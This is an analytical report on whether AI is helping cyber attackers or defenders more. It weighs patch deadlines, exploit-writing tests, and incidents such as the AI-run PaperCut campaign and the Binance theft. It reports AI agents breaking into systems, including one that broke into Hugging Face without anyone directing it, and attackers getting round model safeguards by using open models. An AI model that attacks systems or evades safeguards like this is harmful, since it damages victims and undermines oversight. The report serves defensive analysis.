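According to AFCEA's *CISA Issues Binding Directive on Security Updates to Federal Agencies*, Chris Butera of CISA told reporters that agencies must patch flaws with three or more of these risk factors within three days. An alert from the law firm Wiley Rein, *CISA Directive Highlights Risk-Based Vulnerability Management* (2026), describes the three-day limit for flaws with all four. In those cases agencies must also check whether someone has already broken in. That check matters because a patch doesn't remove an intruder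 who is already inside.

If Butera's description is right, a flaw could qualify for CISA's list before any known attack, which would be a useful change. Abbasi found that the best organisations start patching without waiting for CISA to list a flaw.

The directive also lets agencies postpone many patches. CISA found that only 1% of their vulnerabilities needed a patch within three days, while more than 60% could wait for the next system upgrade. The urgent share may grow if AI makes more exploits easy to automate.

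Three days is far shorter than Verizon's median of 43 days for a complete fix. Butera believes agencies can meet the deadline despite severe cuts to their budgets and staff. Wiley Rein calls the deadlines "aggressive, bordering on unrealistic", and notes that the rules don't cover what to do when no patch exists. Many experts doubted in May that shorter deadlines alone would speed up patching, according to ThreatBeat's *Cyber Briefing* (2026). Their doubts are reasonable, since a deadline doesn't provide an inventory or a spare server. SecurityWeek's *CISA Directs Federal Agencies to Prioritize Security Patches Based on Risk* notes that agencies faced no penalty for missing the deadlines in CISA's earlier directive.

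Agencies have until 7 December 2026 to adopt the new timelines, so there are no results yet. FedRAMP (2026), the programme that approves cloud services for government use, has set the same date for its providers to adopt matching rules. The directive is voluntary for hospitals, utilities and most private companies.

### Who is left behind?

Murphy and Stone argue that AI will hurt organisations with weak security, which they call "trailing-edge organizations", even if it helps the best defenders more than it helps attackers. These organisations run old software and patch slowly, partly because they don't expect anyone to attack them. Murphy and Stone say that has usually been a reasonable assumption so far, because there are far more vulnerable companies than skilled attackers.

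AI can make more attacks profitable by lowering their cost. Suppose an attack takes $20,000 of skilled work and has a one in ten chance of earning a $100,000 ransom. The expected income is only $10,000, so a profit-seeking criminal won't bother. If a model cuts the cost of the work to $2,000, the same attack becomes profitable, even though the victim's defences haven't changed. Murphy and Stone add that AI will help attackers turn published flaws into exploits faster, so slow companies will need to patch faster than today's leading companies do.

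They cite a UK government survey in which only 32% of businesses had a policy of applying security updates within two weeks. The other 68% weren't necessarily slow, since many computers update themselves without any policy. Equifax is better evidence for their claim that knowing about a problem isn't enough. It had a security chief, an IT department and an audit that described its weaknesses, but still failed to fix them in time.

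The economic argument may overstate how many attacks will become profitable. WannaCry earned only about $250,000 from all the computers it infected, which suggests that breaking in can be easier than getting paid. Criminals still have to negotiate with victims and launder money, and a model that finds flaws does little to help with either. But victims can suffer heavy losses even when attackers earn little, as WannaCry's victims did.

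The argument only partly applies to hospitals. WannaCry disrupted many hospitals in England, so they can hardly assume that nobody will attack them. Their difficulty is often practical, because staff can't restart a scanner while a patient is in it and may need the manufacturer's approval before they change its software. Spending more on security would help, and Murphy and Stone cite a 2014 study of healthcare in which voluntary investment before an attack was the strongest sign of good security. But hospitals would still need to keep their equipment running.

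Industrial equipment has a similar problem, because a plant may stop for maintenance only once or twice a year. SANS, a security training organisation, reports that a cyberattack in July 2026 took a small UK power generator offline for four days, around the same time as attacks on several US water utilities. The UK attack had no noticeable effect on the country's power supply. These cases confirm that attackers will target small operators, but SANS doesn't blame slow patching or AI, so they don't confirm Murphy and Stone's explanation.

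Some equipment stays vulnerable for years after researchers disclose a flaw. Schneier quotes someone who used a coding agent to exploit a weakness in voting scanners that 21 US states use, nearly four years after researchers had disclosed it. The agent used their paper and records that anyone can request to analyze how people voted in Georgia's May 2026 primary. The weakness reveals the order in which people cast their ballots, so it threatens the secrecy of the vote, not the count. The case supports Murphy and Stone's view that AI makes old flaws easier to exploit.

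Faster patching doesn't help devices whose makers no longer provide updates. Owners have to replace these devices, disconnect them or put other defences in front of them. When a model finds a new flaw in such a device, publishing the flaw may help attackers more than it helps owners who can't afford a replacement.

### Access to the strongest models

Access to the strongest models has also been uneven and uncertain. Anthropic at first limited Mythos Preview to Project Glasswing's partners and has since widened access for vetted security teams. In June 2026, the US restricted exports of Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 for nearly three weeks over concerns that users could bypass the models' safeguards.

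Safeguards can also hinder defenders. In July, an AI agent broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The company's staff asked commercial models to help analyse the attack, but the models' safeguards blocked the requests, according to Aspen Digital. The staff then switched to GLM-5.2, a Chinese model that anyone can download and run on their own machines.

Aspen Digital argued in August that the US government had put too much effort into restricting models and too little into helping operators of critical infrastructure, such as power and water companies. One reason it gave was that freely available models catch up quickly. The UK's AI Security Institute had judged that one of them, GLM-5.2, was only four to seven months behind the leading models. A restriction can still give software makers a few months' head start, but that helps only if their customers install the fixes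 during that time.

Many small operators may have bigger problems than access to a better model. A water company that buys its control software usually can't see the code, so it can't do much with a model that finds flaws in code. It would gain more from help with its inventory, settings and updates. Aspen Digital also warns that handing out models without people who can check the results "delivers noise without signal".

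The group therefore wants CISA to publish a list of suitable AI tools, with worked examples and training. It also suggests a national council to coordinate this help and a bigger role for local support networks, such as university cybersecurity clinics and state volunteer teams. People who can visit a small utility and find its forgotten machines could be especially valuable.

In July, the US government announced Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse that will coordinate vulnerability reports. Aspen Digital thought the idea was promising but could not tell how Gold Eagle would set priorities or help organisations that lack the resources to fix the flaws they learn about.

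## How much have the same models helped attackers?

Models have helped attackers work faster and probably attack more targets at once, but it is unclear how much extra harm this has caused. In tests, the leading models can write exploits and take over simulated networks. Investigators have also caught criminals and government hackers using models in real attacks. But neither kind of evidence measures attacker uplift, which is how much a model adds to what attackers can do. Measuring it would require knowing how the same attackers would have done without one.

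### Exploits and simulated networks

In the most striking test, Anthropic asked its models to write working exploits for flaws in Firefox's JavaScript engine that Mozilla had already fixed. Opus 4.6 succeeded only twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview succeeded 181 times.

That is a large improvement for one generation of models, but the model tried the same flaws many times, so the 181 successes represent fewer than 181 different flaws. The test also left out Firefox's sandbox, so each success was only one of the steps an attacker would need.

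The UK's AI Security Institute tests whether models can carry out attacks that take many steps. In one simulation, taking over a company network requires 32 steps, from initial reconnaissance to full control. The institute estimated that a human expert would need about 20 hours. In April 2026, Mythos Preview became the first model to finish, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6. However, the network had no defenders, and the model was not penalized for setting off alarms. A real SOC might have noticed the attack in time to stop it.

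Anthropic also tested Mythos Preview on flaws that were already public. The model picked 40 promising ones from a list of 100 in the Linux kernel and wrote working exploits for more than half of them. Two exploits that Anthropic described in detail each took a day or less and cost under $2,000. Anthropic says a skilled researcher used to need days or weeks for such work. That suggests a large speed-up, but the figure for human researchers is a general impression, while the model's time was measured.

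Models have also broken into real companies without a criminal directing them. *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack* (Otto, 2026) reports that the agent that broke into Hugging Face in July was OpenAI's. That break-in is strong evidence that models can succeed outside a simulation, but it doesn't show what attackers have gained from them.

### Google's zero-day case

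Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (May 2026) described the first zero-day exploit that Google believed an attacker had developed with AI. Several criminal groups had planned to use it in a mass attack. The exploit bypassed the second login step, such as a code sent to a phone, in a popular web-based tool for managing computer systems. The criminals would still have needed a valid username and password for each target.

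The flaw was a mistaken assumption in the program's logic about what to trust. Such a flaw doesn't make a program crash, so fuzzing would probably have missed it. Google thinks leading models are good at finding this kind of mistake because they can work out what the developer intended and notice where the code contradicts it. If so, benchmarks that cover only memory errors leave out one of the ways models could help attackers most.

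AI may have helped these criminals obtain a zero-day, but there is no sign that it helped them break into anything. Google warned the software's developers, who released a patch, and says its discovery of the exploit may have prevented the attack. SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that the criminals' own errors had probably also interfered with the exploit.

Google also reported that a North Korean group had sent a model thousands of repetitive prompts to analyse known flaws and test exploits for them. Google judged that managing so many exploits would have been impractical for the group without AI. This directly claims that AI made the attackers more capable, and it is plausible, but it is an analyst's judgement and Google gave no figures to support it.

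### The PaperCut campaign

An attack on PaperCut, software that schools and companies use to manage printing, reached hundreds of victims. The best account is *AI orchestrated campaign against PaperCut NG MF* by GreyNoise, a security firm that studies attackers by luring them to decoy systems. GreyNoise had been following this attacker's server since early July.

PaperCut published a security advisory on 27 August 2026. On 31 August the attacker, who probably spoke Russian, began using AI to compare the unpatched and patched software and to develop exploits. The attacker practised on a private test network while building a list of targets. Just under four hours after starting with an empty workspace, the attacker broke into an organisation in Australia.

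The next morning, hundreds of AI agents began attacking the targets on the list and got into 11 organisations in the first 26 seconds. By the end of 2 September, the campaign had compromised at least 440 PaperCut systems, belonging to 395 identified organisations in 48 countries and others that GreyNoise couldn't identify. Nearly half of the systems were in education, probably because so many schools use PaperCut.

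| How far the attacker got | Victims | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Broke into a PaperCut system | 440 | 100% |
| Collected passwords or other login details | 280 | 64% |
| Took deeper secrets from the system or network | 147 | 33% |
| Gained full control of the organisation's network | 12 | 3% |

The last row makes the campaign look less dangerous than it was. The attacker did not follow up on every break-in straight away, so some of the other networks may have been just as easy to take over. Where the attacker did gain full control, it took 5 to 144 minutes. In at least one case, a Cloudflare firewall blocked the attack. GreyNoise could not tell whether the attacker meant to steal data, demand ransoms or pass the access on to other criminals.

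The agents used a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, whose models anyone can download. The model ran inside Codex, OpenAI's software for coding agents, but the agents didn't use OpenAI's models, so the safeguards on those models didn't apply. Anthropic's restrictions on Mythos Preview didn't protect the victims either, because this attacker didn't need the strongest model.

The attacker had only partial control over the agents. The attacker listed 28 countries to avoid, starting with Russia and China, but GreyNoise's figures include 20 compromised systems in eight of them. The campaign also needed some human input. On the first afternoon, for example, the software stopped to ask for permission to continue.

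### Could the attacker have done it without AI?

The 26 seconds are weak evidence of uplift, because an ordinary script can try a working exploit on thousands of machines very quickly. WannaCry spread widely without language models. AI probably helped more with the preparation. It may also have helped the attacker adapt to different victims' networks and keep the campaign running. On 1 September, for instance, the software found and fixed one of its own bugs and carried on.

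Suppose a skilled attacker without AI would have needed an extra week to prepare. Organisations that installed the patch during that week would have escaped. But many organisations take much longer than a week to patch, so many of the victims would probably still have been exposed.

If the attacker lacked the skill to write the exploits, AI's contribution was much larger, because this attacker might not have attacked anyone without it. The attacker had been attacking devices from other companies since at least July and had a library of public hacking tools, which suggests some experience. But GreyNoise did not report how well the attacker worked without a model, so its data can't show whether the attacker had that skill.

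The timeline is more useful for showing how fast defenders need to patch. The mass attack began five days after the advisory, so organisations that patched within three days, the limit CISA sets for the most urgent flaws, would have been protected.

### Attacks without a person in the loop

In November, Google described what it believes is the first cyberattack that AI ran from start to finish. Otto reports that the attackers' system watched for patches to widely used software, inferred which flaws the patches fixed, and wrote and launched exploits without human help. The code contained comments in Russian, and data on one of the attackers' servers suggested that they were targeting French media, entertainment and education websites.

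Google's description of the threat has changed quickly. In February, Google Threat Intelligence Group said that attackers had achieved "productivity gains" in research, deception and malware development in late 2025. By September, its researchers had described attackers using AI agents to plan, build and carry out a mass theft of login details in under six hours, according to ITPro's *We can assume that all threat actors are using AI in some capacity*.

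These cases suggest that some attackers have moved from asking models for advice to letting them act. But Google chose the cases because they were notable, so they can't show how common automated attacks are. Google also sells security services, which gives it a reason to emphasise new threats. Still, the attackers' own code and servers are better evidence than a general warning.

Automated attackers also make a lot of mistakes. After developers patched two flaws in the PHP programming language on 21 October, hundreds of supposed exploits appeared within days. Google found that most of them didn't work and that AI had probably written them. AI-written exploits may soon improve, as AI-written bug reports did. Even now, a failed exploit does little to hold attackers back, since they can try the next one.

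Google's researchers say that the new tools give up stealth for speed and leave obvious traces. That should help security operations centers detect them, if someone reads the alerts quickly enough. *Google Issues Ominous Warning* (Kidwai, 2026) says that exposed passwords and unpatched flaws are still the best routes into a company. Basic precautions should therefore still stop many AI-run attacks.

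### What banned users asked Claude to do

When Anthropic detects attackers using its models, it can see what they asked the models to do. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) analysed 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. All the accounts used models that were generally available at the time, so the results don't cover Mythos Preview.

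About two thirds of the users wanted help writing malware, and a similar share wanted help disguising files or code. Only 6.5% used Claude to move from one machine to another inside a victim's network. Attackers seem to have used models mostly to prepare for attacks, though their use began to shift slightly towards live operations in the second half of the year.

Guru and colleagues scored each account's risk from 0 to 100, based on the user's intent and skill, how much the model could contribute, and the actual or potential harm. The share of accounts with at least a medium score rose from 33% in the first six months to 56% in the second. The researchers take this as a sign that AI is making it easier for attackers to carry out more sophisticated operations.

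The increase is hard to interpret. Anthropic acknowledges that better detection may explain part of it. The score also depends on what the model can do, so a better model could raise it even if attackers achieve nothing more. Guru and colleagues add that the scores measure how concerning a case is and don't predict whether an attack will succeed. They also say that more attackers are using AI. That may well be true, but their sample can't show whether the total is growing, because they chose accounts with records detailed enough to analyse.

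Users' technical skill was only weakly correlated (0.28) with the rest of their risk score. This may mean that less skilled attackers can now get help with advanced steps they couldn't have taken alone. But Claude rated users' skill from their prompts and tools, and users who asked for help with a difficult step may not have completed it.

The highest-scoring attackers were a group of spies whose campaign Anthropic had disclosed in November 2025. They used about 30 techniques, no more than some low-risk users did, but they differed in how much they let Claude do by itself. Claude explored victims' networks, chose what to try next and gathered data, while people set the strategy and directed the final theft. The group broke into government and critical-infrastructure targets in several countries, so this case includes evidence of real harm as well as worrying prompts.

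### How investigators infer that attackers used AI

The quality of the evidence depends on what investigators can see. Anthropic's records of activity on Claude are good evidence of what users asked for, but they usually contain much less about what happened to the victims. Anthropic also can't see attackers who use another company's model or run one on their own machines. GreyNoise studied the PaperCut attacker's tools and servers directly, so there is little doubt that AI was involved in that campaign.

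In the zero-day case, Google had to infer from the exploit's code that a language model was involved. The script contained long explanatory comments, detailed help menus, textbook-style formatting and an invented severity score for the flaw. Google said it had "high confidence" that a model had helped find the flaw and write the exploit, though it didn't think the model was its own Gemini.

The code is much better evidence that AI wrote the exploit than that it found the flaw. A person could find a flaw and then ask a model to write the script. Suppose AI writes 80 of every 100 exploits but finds the flaw in only 20 of those 80. An investigator who recognised all 80 and concluded each time that AI had also found the flaw would be wrong three times out of four. Google also based its view on the kind of flaw, which is one that models are good at finding, but people find such flaws too.

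Investigators can also miss AI use. An attacker can delete the telltale comments, or run a downloaded model that leaves no records with an AI company. Careful attackers are more likely to do this, so the known cases may overrepresent careless attackers.

Detecting AI in attacks will become less informative as more attackers use it. John Hultquist, Google's chief threat analyst, told ITPro that people can now assume all attackers use AI in some way and have benefited from it. If he is right, finding signs of AI in an attack gives researchers almost no evidence of whether AI affected the outcome, and they have few attackers who work without AI for comparison.

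### The Binance theft

The theft of about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance in late October 2026 shows how hard it is to measure how much AI helped the attackers in a single incident. The FBI blamed a North Korean group known as TraderTraitor (Fadilpašić, 2026, *FBI confirms it thinks North Korean hackers hit Binance in record cryptocurrency heist*). People began linking the theft to AI before Binance published its findings. On 30 October, one commentator warned of a coming "bloodbath of AI hacking" (Sinkewicz, 2026, *Expert warns of 'AI hacking bloodbath' following massive Binance cryptocurrency theft*).

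Binance's founder, Changpeng Zhao, then said that "AI is just making hacking so much easier now". 24/7 Wall St.'s *Binance's $6.3 Billion Hack* (2026) presented this as blaming AI for the theft, but the quote is about hacking in general. Zhao also has an obvious interest in drawing attention away from mistakes at Binance.

Binance's own account gives AI a different role. The company said the attackers used a fake job interview, a tampered developer tool and one of its internal AI tools (Constantin, 2026, *Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack*). Ori Segal, a security executive, argued in The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says* that the internal tool was the only new element and that the other steps didn't require AI.

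If Segal is right, the most important AI in the theft was the victim's own. Companies give their AI tools access to code and data so the tools can be useful, and an intruder who takes control of one may get the same access. Restricting who can use the strongest models would do little to prevent this.

The FBI blamed the same North Korean group for stealing about $1.5 billion from another exchange, Bybit, in February 2025, before today's agents existed. That weakens the case that AI made the Binance theft possible, although the group may have had some help from AI in 2025 too.

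Even a complete record of the attack might not be enough to determine how much the AI tool helped. Binance's logs might show exactly how the attackers used it, but not what they would have done without it. If they could have found another way in after two more weeks, the tool saved them only that time, but if it was their only way past the last barrier, the entire $6.3 billion depended on it.

Researchers could answer this better with an experiment like the ones Microsoft ran with security analysts. They could hire professional penetration testers, give a random half of them a model, and have everyone attack copies of the same defended network. That would measure how much a model helps people who already know how to break into computers. It would miss people who would never have attempted an attack without AI, and they could matter more.

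## Are the defensive gains keeping pace with the attacks?

Defenders are probably not speeding up as much as attackers, though much of the attackers' acceleration came before AI could have caused it. Attackers are using more flaws than in 2025, and organisations were already taking longer to patch. However, the number of flaws attackers use has grown more slowly than the number researchers publish, and breach statistics don't separate AI's effect from other causes.

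The results for attackers and defenders are in different units. Microsoft's phishing trial measured threats found per minute, Mozilla counted the bugs it fixed, and Anthropic counted working exploits. The exploit count rose the most, but Mozilla had already fixed the flaws those exploits used, so the rise doesn't mean attackers gained the most. Likewise, defenders gain little from finding threats faster if those threats would have done no harm.

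A fair comparison needs a measure that attackers push up and defenders push down, such as how long a system is open to attack, how many flaws attackers use or how much damage they do.

### Time to exploit and time to patch

Mandiant, a Google-owned company that investigates break-ins, has published estimates of the average time to exploit since 2018. It counts from the release of the patch, so the figure is negative if the attack came first. Information Security Buzz gives the figures up to 2023, and Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds* gives the later ones:

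| Period | Average time to exploit |
|---|---|
| 2018–19 | 63 days |
| Early 2021 | 44 days |
| 2022 | 32 days |
| 2023 | 5 days |
| 2024 | −1 day |
| 2025 (estimate) | −7 days |

This can be compared with how long defenders take to patch:

exposure = time to patch − time to exploit

Suppose a company takes 60 days to install a patch, the slow end of the 30 to 60 days that CERT-EU considers typical. It then buys AI tools that halve this to 30 days. Meanwhile, time to exploit falls from 44 days to −7:

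| Time to patch | Time to exploit | Exposure |
|---|---|---|
| 60 days | 44 days | 16 days |
| 30 days | 44 days | None (patched 14 days before the first attack) |
| 60 days | −7 days | 67 days |
| 30 days | −7 days | 37 days |

The company is exposed for more than twice as long as before, even though it patches twice as fast. The tools were still worth buying, because without them its exposure would have been 67 days. But seven of the 37 days come before the patch exists, so faster patching can't remove them. The company would need other protection for that week, such as a firewall rule or tighter limits on who can reach the system. The example is also optimistic, because it assumes that patching has sped up, while Verizon's median time to patch has risen.

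### What the average hides

Mandiant's average covers only the flaws that attackers are known to have used, which for 2023 was 138, a tiny share of those published. Most flaws never lead to a known attack, so a company that patches one late usually comes to no harm.

The average can also be negative when attackers usually strike after the patch. If attackers first use nine flaws ten days after their patches and a tenth flaw 160 days before its patch, the average is −7 days. Exploitation does routinely happen before a patch is out, as Kutscher (2026) infers from the −7 in *M-Trends 2026*, but it already did when the average was 32 days. According to CPO Magazine's *Mandiant*, zero-days made up 61% to 62% of the exploited flaws in earlier years and 70% in 2023.

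More zero-days would pull the average down even if attackers were no quicker to use flaws that already had a patch. Help Net Security's *Defenders must adapt to shrinking exploitation timelines* reports that in 2023 there were more zero-days and attackers were also quicker to use patched flaws. Of the 41 flaws first used after a patch, attackers used 56% within a month and all but two within six months. In earlier years, at least a quarter took longer than six months.

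Some of this speed-up may not be real. In October 2024, Mandiant published its analysis of flaws disclosed in 2023, so it could not include any that attackers first used in 2025. Such late cases would have raised the average. The same problem could affect the estimate for 2025. CPO Magazine adds that victims often don't disclose the date of the first attack, or give only the month or quarter, and that better detection may now reveal early attacks that investigators used to miss.

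Subtracting the average time to attack from the average time to patch also gives only a rough estimate of exposure. Suppose attackers start using half of all flaws on the day the patch is released and the other half 88 days later, for an average of 44 days. A company that patches on day 60 is exposed to the first half for 60 days and is never exposed to the second half. Its average exposure is therefore 30 days, while subtracting 44 from 60 gives 16.

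AI agents can't explain most of the decline, even if all of it is real. The average fell by 70 days between 2018–19 and 2025, and 58 days of that drop had occurred by 2023. In mid-2025, the best model in the main CyberGym comparison still reproduced fewer than a fifth of the known flaws it was tested on, even with a description of each one.

Newer data from VulnCheck are mixed. Its *State of Exploitation 1H 2026* (2026) covers flaws whose first evidence of exploitation appeared in the first half of the year. The median time from publication to that evidence was 80 days, down from 120 in 2025. But the share exploited on or before the day of publication also fell, from 29% to 23%. About 30% of the flaws had been public for more than a year, so attackers are still finding new opportunities in old, unpatched machines.

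VulnCheck's 80 days and Mandiant's −7 are compatible because VulnCheck reports a median rather than a mean and includes flaws of any age. It also counts many more flaws, a third of them in website-management software, mostly WordPress plugins.

### After the break-in

Defenders also have to stop intruders who are already inside from spreading. TechInformed reports that the criminals CrowdStrike tracked in 2025 took an average of 29 minutes to move from the first machine to another, a measure called "breakout time". In Microsoft's field study, teams with Copilot needed roughly 40 minutes to resolve an incident once an analyst had opened it. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because most of those incidents were probably less serious than a break-in and an analyst can disconnect a machine before finishing the investigation. But they suggest that a 30% time saving may not be enough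 to contain a typical intruder.

Attackers can also get much faster without AI. Some criminals break into networks and hand over access to another group, such as a ransomware gang. According to Kutscher, the median time between the break-in and the handover fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025 because the groups now cooperate more closely. The first group often installs the second group's malware during the break-in. A researcher who saw only these two figures might easily have credited AI.

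### How many flaws do attackers use?

Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (September 2026) concludes that AI is measurably changing the pace of both discovery and exploitation. The evidence is stronger for discovery, as monthly disclosures rose from 5,045 in January to 10,740 in August. Google also counted 141 exploited flaws in those eight months, compared with 127 in all of 2025, Greig reports.

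Most of the increase in exploited flaws from 2025 to 2026 came from flaws that already had a patch. *AI-Found Vulnerabilities More Likely to Enable RCE, Google Says* (Mascellino, 2026) gives an average of 10.5 exploited flaws a month in 2025 and 18 in 2026. Zero-days rose from eight a month to 11, so exploited flaws that already had a patch must have risen from two or three a month to about seven. August 2026 had 22 zero-days. Without that month, the 2026 zero-day average would be about nine, hardly more than in 2025.

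This is partly good news for defenders, because they can apply the patches. It also fits the idea that attackers use AI to work out exploits from patches, though Google's researchers say only that this is possible, and exploitation was growing before the strongest models arrived. Rapid7 (2026), another security vendor, found that the number of newly disclosed serious flaws under attack rose from 71 to 146 in 2025.

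Other counts show smaller increases than Google's:

| Count | Periods compared | Exploited flaws | Published flaws |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | January–August 2026 with the 2025 monthly average | Up about 70% | Monthly total doubled between January and August |
| CISA's catalogue, as analysed by Talos | One year with the previous year | Up 37% | Up 105% |
| VulnCheck | First half of 2026 with second half of 2025 | Up 10% | Up 45% |

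VulnCheck's data stop in June, so they miss the jump in August. The two firms also seem to count different things. VulnCheck recorded 495 exploited flaws in six months, a monthly rate more than four times Google's. It included flaws from any year, while Google, as Greig describes the study, counted flaws that were both disclosed and exploited in the period. If attackers switched from old flaws to new ones, Google's count would rise while VulnCheck's stayed the same.

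All three counts show exploitation growing more slowly than disclosure. VulnCheck's ratio of newly exploited flaws to newly published ones fell from 2.7% in late 2023 to 1.4% in the first half of 2026. But publishing thousands of trivial flaws would lower this ratio without protecting anyone. Security teams have to deal with the number of flaws under attack, which has risen on all three counts. VulnCheck warns that attacks often come months or years after disclosure, so more of the flaws published in 2026 may yet be exploited.

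### Do attackers use the flaws that AI finds?

By November, VulnCheck had found evidence of attacks on two of the 442 published flaws that Anthropic is credited with finding, or 0.45%. Its report on the first half of the year covers a wider set of 1,061 flaws found with AI. Attackers had used 14 of them (1.3%). VulnCheck compares this with 1.4% for all flaws and concludes that flaws found with AI are no more likely than others to be attacked.

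The comparison is flawed because the numerator of the 1.4% includes old flaws that attackers used for the first time in 2026. VulnCheck's figures imply that about 35,000 flaws were new in the first half of the year and that attackers used roughly 200 of them, or about 0.6%, within 31 days of publication. Anthropic's 0.45% is close to that 0.6%, and the 1.3% for the wider set is about twice it. The difference may mean little, since 14 is a small number and many of the AI-found flaws had probably been public for longer than 31 days. But VulnCheck's data don't show that the two rates are equal.

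There is reason to expect AI-found flaws to be more attractive to attackers. Half of the AI-found flaws that Google identified allowed remote code execution, which lets an attacker run programs on someone else's machine, compared with 26% of other flaws. Mascellino reports that Google thinks this is largely because researchers point their agents at important systems, so the difference doesn't show that models are especially good at finding dangerous flaws. Google also says that public records undercount the flaws AI has found.

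In one case, a defender's discovery probably helped attackers. An agent from Hacktron AI found a serious flaw in BeyondTrust's remote-access software, and one group of attackers was using it within four days of disclosure. Five more groups followed within a week. They stole data and installed further malicious software, according to Greig. Someone else might have found the flaw later and kept it secret, which could have been worse, but this discovery harmed customers who were slow to patch.

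The exploitation of only two flaws out of 442 could be a sign of successful defence. Perhaps maintainers fixed the flaws, users installed the fixes, and attackers found too few vulnerable machines to make an attack worthwhile. If Anthropic found a flaw that a criminal would otherwise have discovered a month later, the data would not show the benefit, because there would be no attack to record.

Or attackers may not have wanted these flaws. They ignore most flaws. Even among those disclosed in 2023 that had a public working exploit or demonstration, 72% had no known attacks, according to Help Net Security. Attackers quickly used a simple flaw in a WordPress payment plugin, but took much longer to attack a famous one in Fortinet's network equipment, which was harder to exploit reliably. If many of the flaws Anthropic found are in code that attackers can hardly reach, fixing them quickly would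 make little difference.

Researchers could test these explanations by pairing each flaw with a similar one that people had found in the same kind of software at about the same time. They would compare how many machines still lacked each patch and how often attackers used each flaw. If attackers ignored the flaws Anthropic found even where many machines were unpatched, those flaws were probably unattractive to them. VulnCheck's count of two can't show which explanation is right, and it also depends on somebody noticing the attacks.

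AI products have also become targets. VulnCheck lists 28 flaws in AI systems that attackers began using in the first half of 2026, almost 6% of its total. Attackers who broke into Langflow, a tool for building AI agents, stole login details and installed cryptocurrency miners. A company that adopts AI for defense therefore has more software to protect.

### Breaches and losses

Mandiant's records of break-ins come closer to measuring harm. One widely cited figure is dwell time, or how long an intruder stays in a network before anyone notices. The median rose from 11 days in 2024 to 14 in 2025. Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026) attributes most of the increase to spies and to North Koreans who had taken IT jobs under false identities. Both kinds of case had a median dwell time of 122 days.

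Dwell time is a poor measure of defence when the mix of attackers changes. Ransomware gangs have to announce themselves to get paid, and in 44% of Mandiant's ransomware cases in 2025 the victim first heard of the break-in from the attackers. More ransomware therefore tends to shorten dwell time. Between 2022 and 2023 the median fell from 16 days to 10, while ransomware's share of Mandiant's cases rose from 18% to 23%, according to CRN's *5 Big Takeaways From Mandiant’s 2024 Threat Report*. By 2025 ransomware's share had dropped to 13%, and the median had gone back up. Some of the earlier fall in the median may have come from gangs revealing themselves sooner, and some of the later rise may be due to ransomware's smaller share of cases.

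Mandiant's detection figures are more encouraging. In 2025, 52% of victims found the first evidence of the break-in themselves, up from 43%. They typically took about nine days, compared with 25 days for victims who heard from an outsider. We would expect this if SOCs were improving, but the figures don't separate victims that used AI from those that didn't. SecurityWeek also cautions that Mandiant's data come from its own work and aren't global statistics.

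The ways attackers get in are changing too. Email phishing accounted for 14% of Mandiant's cases in 2024 and 6% in 2025, while phishing by telephone rose to 11%. Kutscher credits better automated controls for the decline in email phishing. Sorting suspicious emails may therefore matter less than it used to, even if an agent does it very well, because criminals have started phoning the help desk instead. Exploits remained the most common way in, at 32%. ComplexDiscovery cites IBM data in which they accounted for 40% of incidents.

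A lower share of ransomware cases doesn't necessarily mean less harm. Kutscher describes gangs that delete backups and attack recovery systems, which makes each attack harder to recover from.

Mandiant does not consider 2025 a year in which breaches were "the direct result of AI" and blames most of them on human and systemic failures. Its judgement is credible because its staff spent over 500,000 hours investigating the cases. But the judgement predates the PaperCut campaign and the other automated attacks of 2026, so it is weak evidence about the current year.

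Financial losses are hard to use as a measure of harm because a few huge incidents can dominate the total. The theft of about $6.3 billion from Binance in October 2026, for example, does not show how well thousands of other companies defended themselves. Ransom payments can fall because victims refuse to pay, as happened in 2024. Insurance claims leave out uninsured victims and can fall because insurers turn away risky customers.

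Insurers could still test whether AI security tools reduce breaches, because they know who their customers are and what they claim. An insurer could offer a tool to a random half of its customers and compare the two groups' claims. If 2% of companies normally suffer a serious breach each year and the tool prevents a quarter of those breaches, the insurer would need about 11,000 companies in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the effect within a year.

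### Agents against agents

A contest makes it much easier to compare attack and defence, because the same model can do both. Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues ran 23 matches on Hack The Box, a platform for practising attacks and defence (*Cybersecurity AI*, 2025). In each 15-minute match, two teams received identical vulnerable machines. Each team had one agent to defend its own machine and another to attack the opponent's, and all the agents ran on Claude Sonnet 4.

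The result depended on what counted as a successful defence. The percentages are shares of the 46 team performances:

| Measure of success | Share of teams |
|---|---|
| Attack: got into the opponent's machine | 28.3% |
| Defence: patched at least one flaw | 54.3% |
| Defence: patched a flaw and kept every service running | 23.9% |
| Defence: did both and kept the opponent out | 15.2% |

By the loosest standard, defenders were well ahead, and the difference was statistically significant (p = 0.019). The lead disappeared when they also had to keep their services running. By the strictest standard, attackers were 13 points ahead, but with so few matches that gap could be due to chance. A rough 95% confidence interval runs from a defender lead of about 4 points to an attacker lead of about 30, so the study doesn't show that the sides were equal.

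The requirement to keep services running is realistic, since a company needs its website to keep working while it defends it. The requirement also affected the results. Twelve of the 23 matches were draws, and only three of the 11 wins came from capturing the opponent's data. The other eight must have depended on the points for availability, so defenders often lost by damaging their own machines.

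Attackers failed to get in about 72% of the time, but the strictest standard still counted a defence as failed if the team hadn't patched anything. This makes the standard harder on defenders than it looks, although they also got credit when an attack failed only because the attacker was incompetent.

The setting also gave defenders unusual advantages and attackers unusual handicaps. Defenders fully controlled a single machine, knew that an attack was coming, and could install a fix without waiting for a maintenance period. Attackers started with only the machine's address and had 15 minutes, whereas the PaperCut attacker spent hours preparing and could choose among hundreds of victims.

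The researchers urge defenders to adopt such tools, and some of them work for Alias Robotics, which makes the agent software in the study. The model is also several generations old. A new contest with current models could give the attackers days to prepare and make the defenders protect a whole network, with real users who complain when something stops working.

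## What do forecasts of the offense-defense balance assume, and how have they fared?

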